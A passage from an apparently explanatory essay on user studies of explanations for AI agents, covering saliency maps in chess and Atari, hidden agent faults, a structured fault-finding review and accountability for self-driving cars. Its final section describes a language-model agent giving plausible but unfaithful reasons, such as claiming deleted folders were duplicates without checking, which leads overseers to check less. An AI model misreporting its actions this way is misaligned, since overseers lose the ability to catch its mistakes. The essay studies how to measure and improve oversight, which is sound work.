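| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

The text of the published paper is inconsistent with this table. It describes the maps by Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better" than no map, but in the table, players who used them solved less than half as many puzzles and took longer. The paper's introduction reports gains over existing methods of nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time, which don't match any simple comparison in the table either. The result for SARFA is clear in both the text and the table, but how much the other maps hurt players' performance is less certain.

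If every player tried every puzzle and the four conditions were equally common, each percentage would come from about 150 attempts. The gap of 16 percentage points between SARFA and no map would then be nearly three standard errors. This calculation overstates the certainty, because attempts by the same player are not independent.

*Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, by Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), used chess puzzles with one correct move each, according to a summary of the paper. A map that highlights the pieces behind that move is a good hint. If the chess program had chosen a bad move, an equally clear map would have drawn players' attention to the pieces behind the mistake. To test for that, the researchers would have had to include puzzles that the program got wrong and ask players whether to accept its move.

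Yin and Neubig's small trial with graduate students included wrong answers by the model, and their contrastive maps helped little with those. An overseer who judged the maps by the overall result would overestimate how much they helped with the model's mistakes.

### Finding faults

The method by Greydanus and colleagues, which seemed to confuse the chess players, did better at a different task. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), they tested whether non-experts could use their maps to reason about game-playing agents, some of which had learned to rely on hint pixels added to the screen by the researchers. Anderson and colleagues cite this as evidence that maps are useful when an agent is looking at the wrong thing.

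The two results are compatible. A chess player looking for a move has little use for a map that highlights everything the program responds to. But someone checking whether an agent relies on the wrong things may want such a map, because an agent that depends on a few stray pixels has a problem whatever it does next. The pixels were also easy to recognise as a fault because they aren't part of the game. Write access and the word "temporary" in a folder's name would not stand out in the same way on a map of the museum agent's inputs.

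Anderson and colleagues' tank agent had a fault that was harder to see. During training, it sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and it learned to predict such accidents. The random actions stopped after training, but the agent still predicted large losses from damage to its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. This barely showed in its actions, because it apparently never attacked its own side when it had another choice.

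Only eight of the 124 participants described this fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half of the participants saw the bars, so roughly one in eight of that group described the fault. Others may have noticed it without writing it down, since the count comes from participants' descriptions of how the agent worked. Juozapaitis and colleagues had used the same kind of explanation and found a hidden weakness in their moon-landing agents by examining the values. This trial gives some idea of how often other people would find such a weakness.

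Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked 65 participants only to find problems in an agent's decisions. The participants had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. They watched the agent play a version of StarCraft II, and the researchers told them in advance that it would lose.

Everyone saw the same explanation, which showed five of the 20 actions the agent had considered, what it predicted would happen after each, and how likely it estimated it was to win. The explanation contained ten faults, five at each of two decisions. Khanna and colleagues based them on actual mistakes by the agent, and exaggerated some that were too small to notice.

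One fault was that the agent predicted a building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. Another was that it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% if it bought one marine, but 0.1% if it bought two. Either fault could lead to a bad choice, and a person who knew the game could recognise these faults without knowing how the agent worked.

Half of the participants also followed a procedure that Khanna and colleagues adapted from the US Army's *after-action review*, a structured discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. After each decision, they wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They then went through the explanation one row at a time, answering similar questions about each problem they found. The other half wrote down only what the agent had done and searched the explanation in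 any order.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct (precision) | 18% | 12% |

Participants received separate credit for locating a fault and for describing it. Those who followed the review found more faults of both kinds, and their reports were also more accurate, so they weren't just guessing more often. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their average recall was closer to three times as high.

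This is the most useful result for overseers from these trials, because it measures faults found and both groups had the same explanation. How people used the explanation made a large difference. One review question asked participants what they would change, which required them to name a foil, as a contrastive question does. But the trial didn't test that question separately from the other questions, the row-by-row search or the labels participants could attach to problems, so any of these could have produced the gain.

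Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, although they had been told to expect problems and each decision contained five. At the museum, about one deletion in 67 would be bad, and an overseer would probably search less hard after seeing a few dozen good ones. Every group in the trial received an explanation, so the trial can't show how much the explanation itself helped.

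### Working out who was responsible

An overseer may also have to judge a choice after something has gone wrong. In *Towards Accountability* (2021), Omeiza, Webb and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation for self-driving cars with 101 people. According to Winikoff, those who received contrastive explanations didn't understand the car's behaviour significantly better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

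It makes sense that a contrast would help more with accountability than with general understanding. To decide whether a car was at fault, people have to compare what it did with what it could have done, and a contrastive explanation gives them that comparison. Knowing that a car can accelerate helps people understand how it works, but it isn't enough to tell them whether the car or another driver caused a crash.

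People who assign accountability already know about the crash or near miss. The museum's overseer might approve the deletion on the night it happened, and still assign accountability well after a lender asked for the missing contract. The trial supports using contrastive explanations in incident investigations, but it doesn't show that they help anyone notice an incident.

### Explanations that discourage checking

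None of these trials asked people to oversee a language-model agent. Most of the explanations of agents' choices came from a program that could read the agent's values, predictions or rules, or measure how it responded to changed inputs. A language-model agent can write its own explanation, which may be persuasive without being faithful. This can lead to *over-reliance*, in which people accept an agent's choice when they should have checked it.

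An explanation can do harm in this way even if it exposes some faults. Suppose the museum's overseer has no explanations and opens 30% of the deleted folders at random, which catches 30% of the bad deletions. The agent then starts giving reasons, and the overseer opens only folders for which the reason looks wrong. Let *q* be the share of bad deletions for which the stated reason reveals the mistake. The overseer now catches a share *q* of them, so the explanations help only if

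*q* > 0.3

The overseer will probably open the folder if the agent writes "I took the name 'Temporary exhibitions' to mean that the files were temporary", but will probably move on if it writes "these were duplicates" without having checked for copies. If 80% of the bad deletions came with the second kind of explanation, *q* would be 0.2, and the museum would catch fewer mistakes than it did with random checks. The overseer could limit the loss by still opening some folders whose explanations look fine.

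Asking people whether they found the explanations helpful wouldn't reveal this loss. They would have opened fewer folders and seen plausible reasons for most deletions, and they wouldn't know about the mistakes they had missed. A trial could measure the loss by planting bad deletions and comparing how many of them people catch with each kind of explanation and with none.
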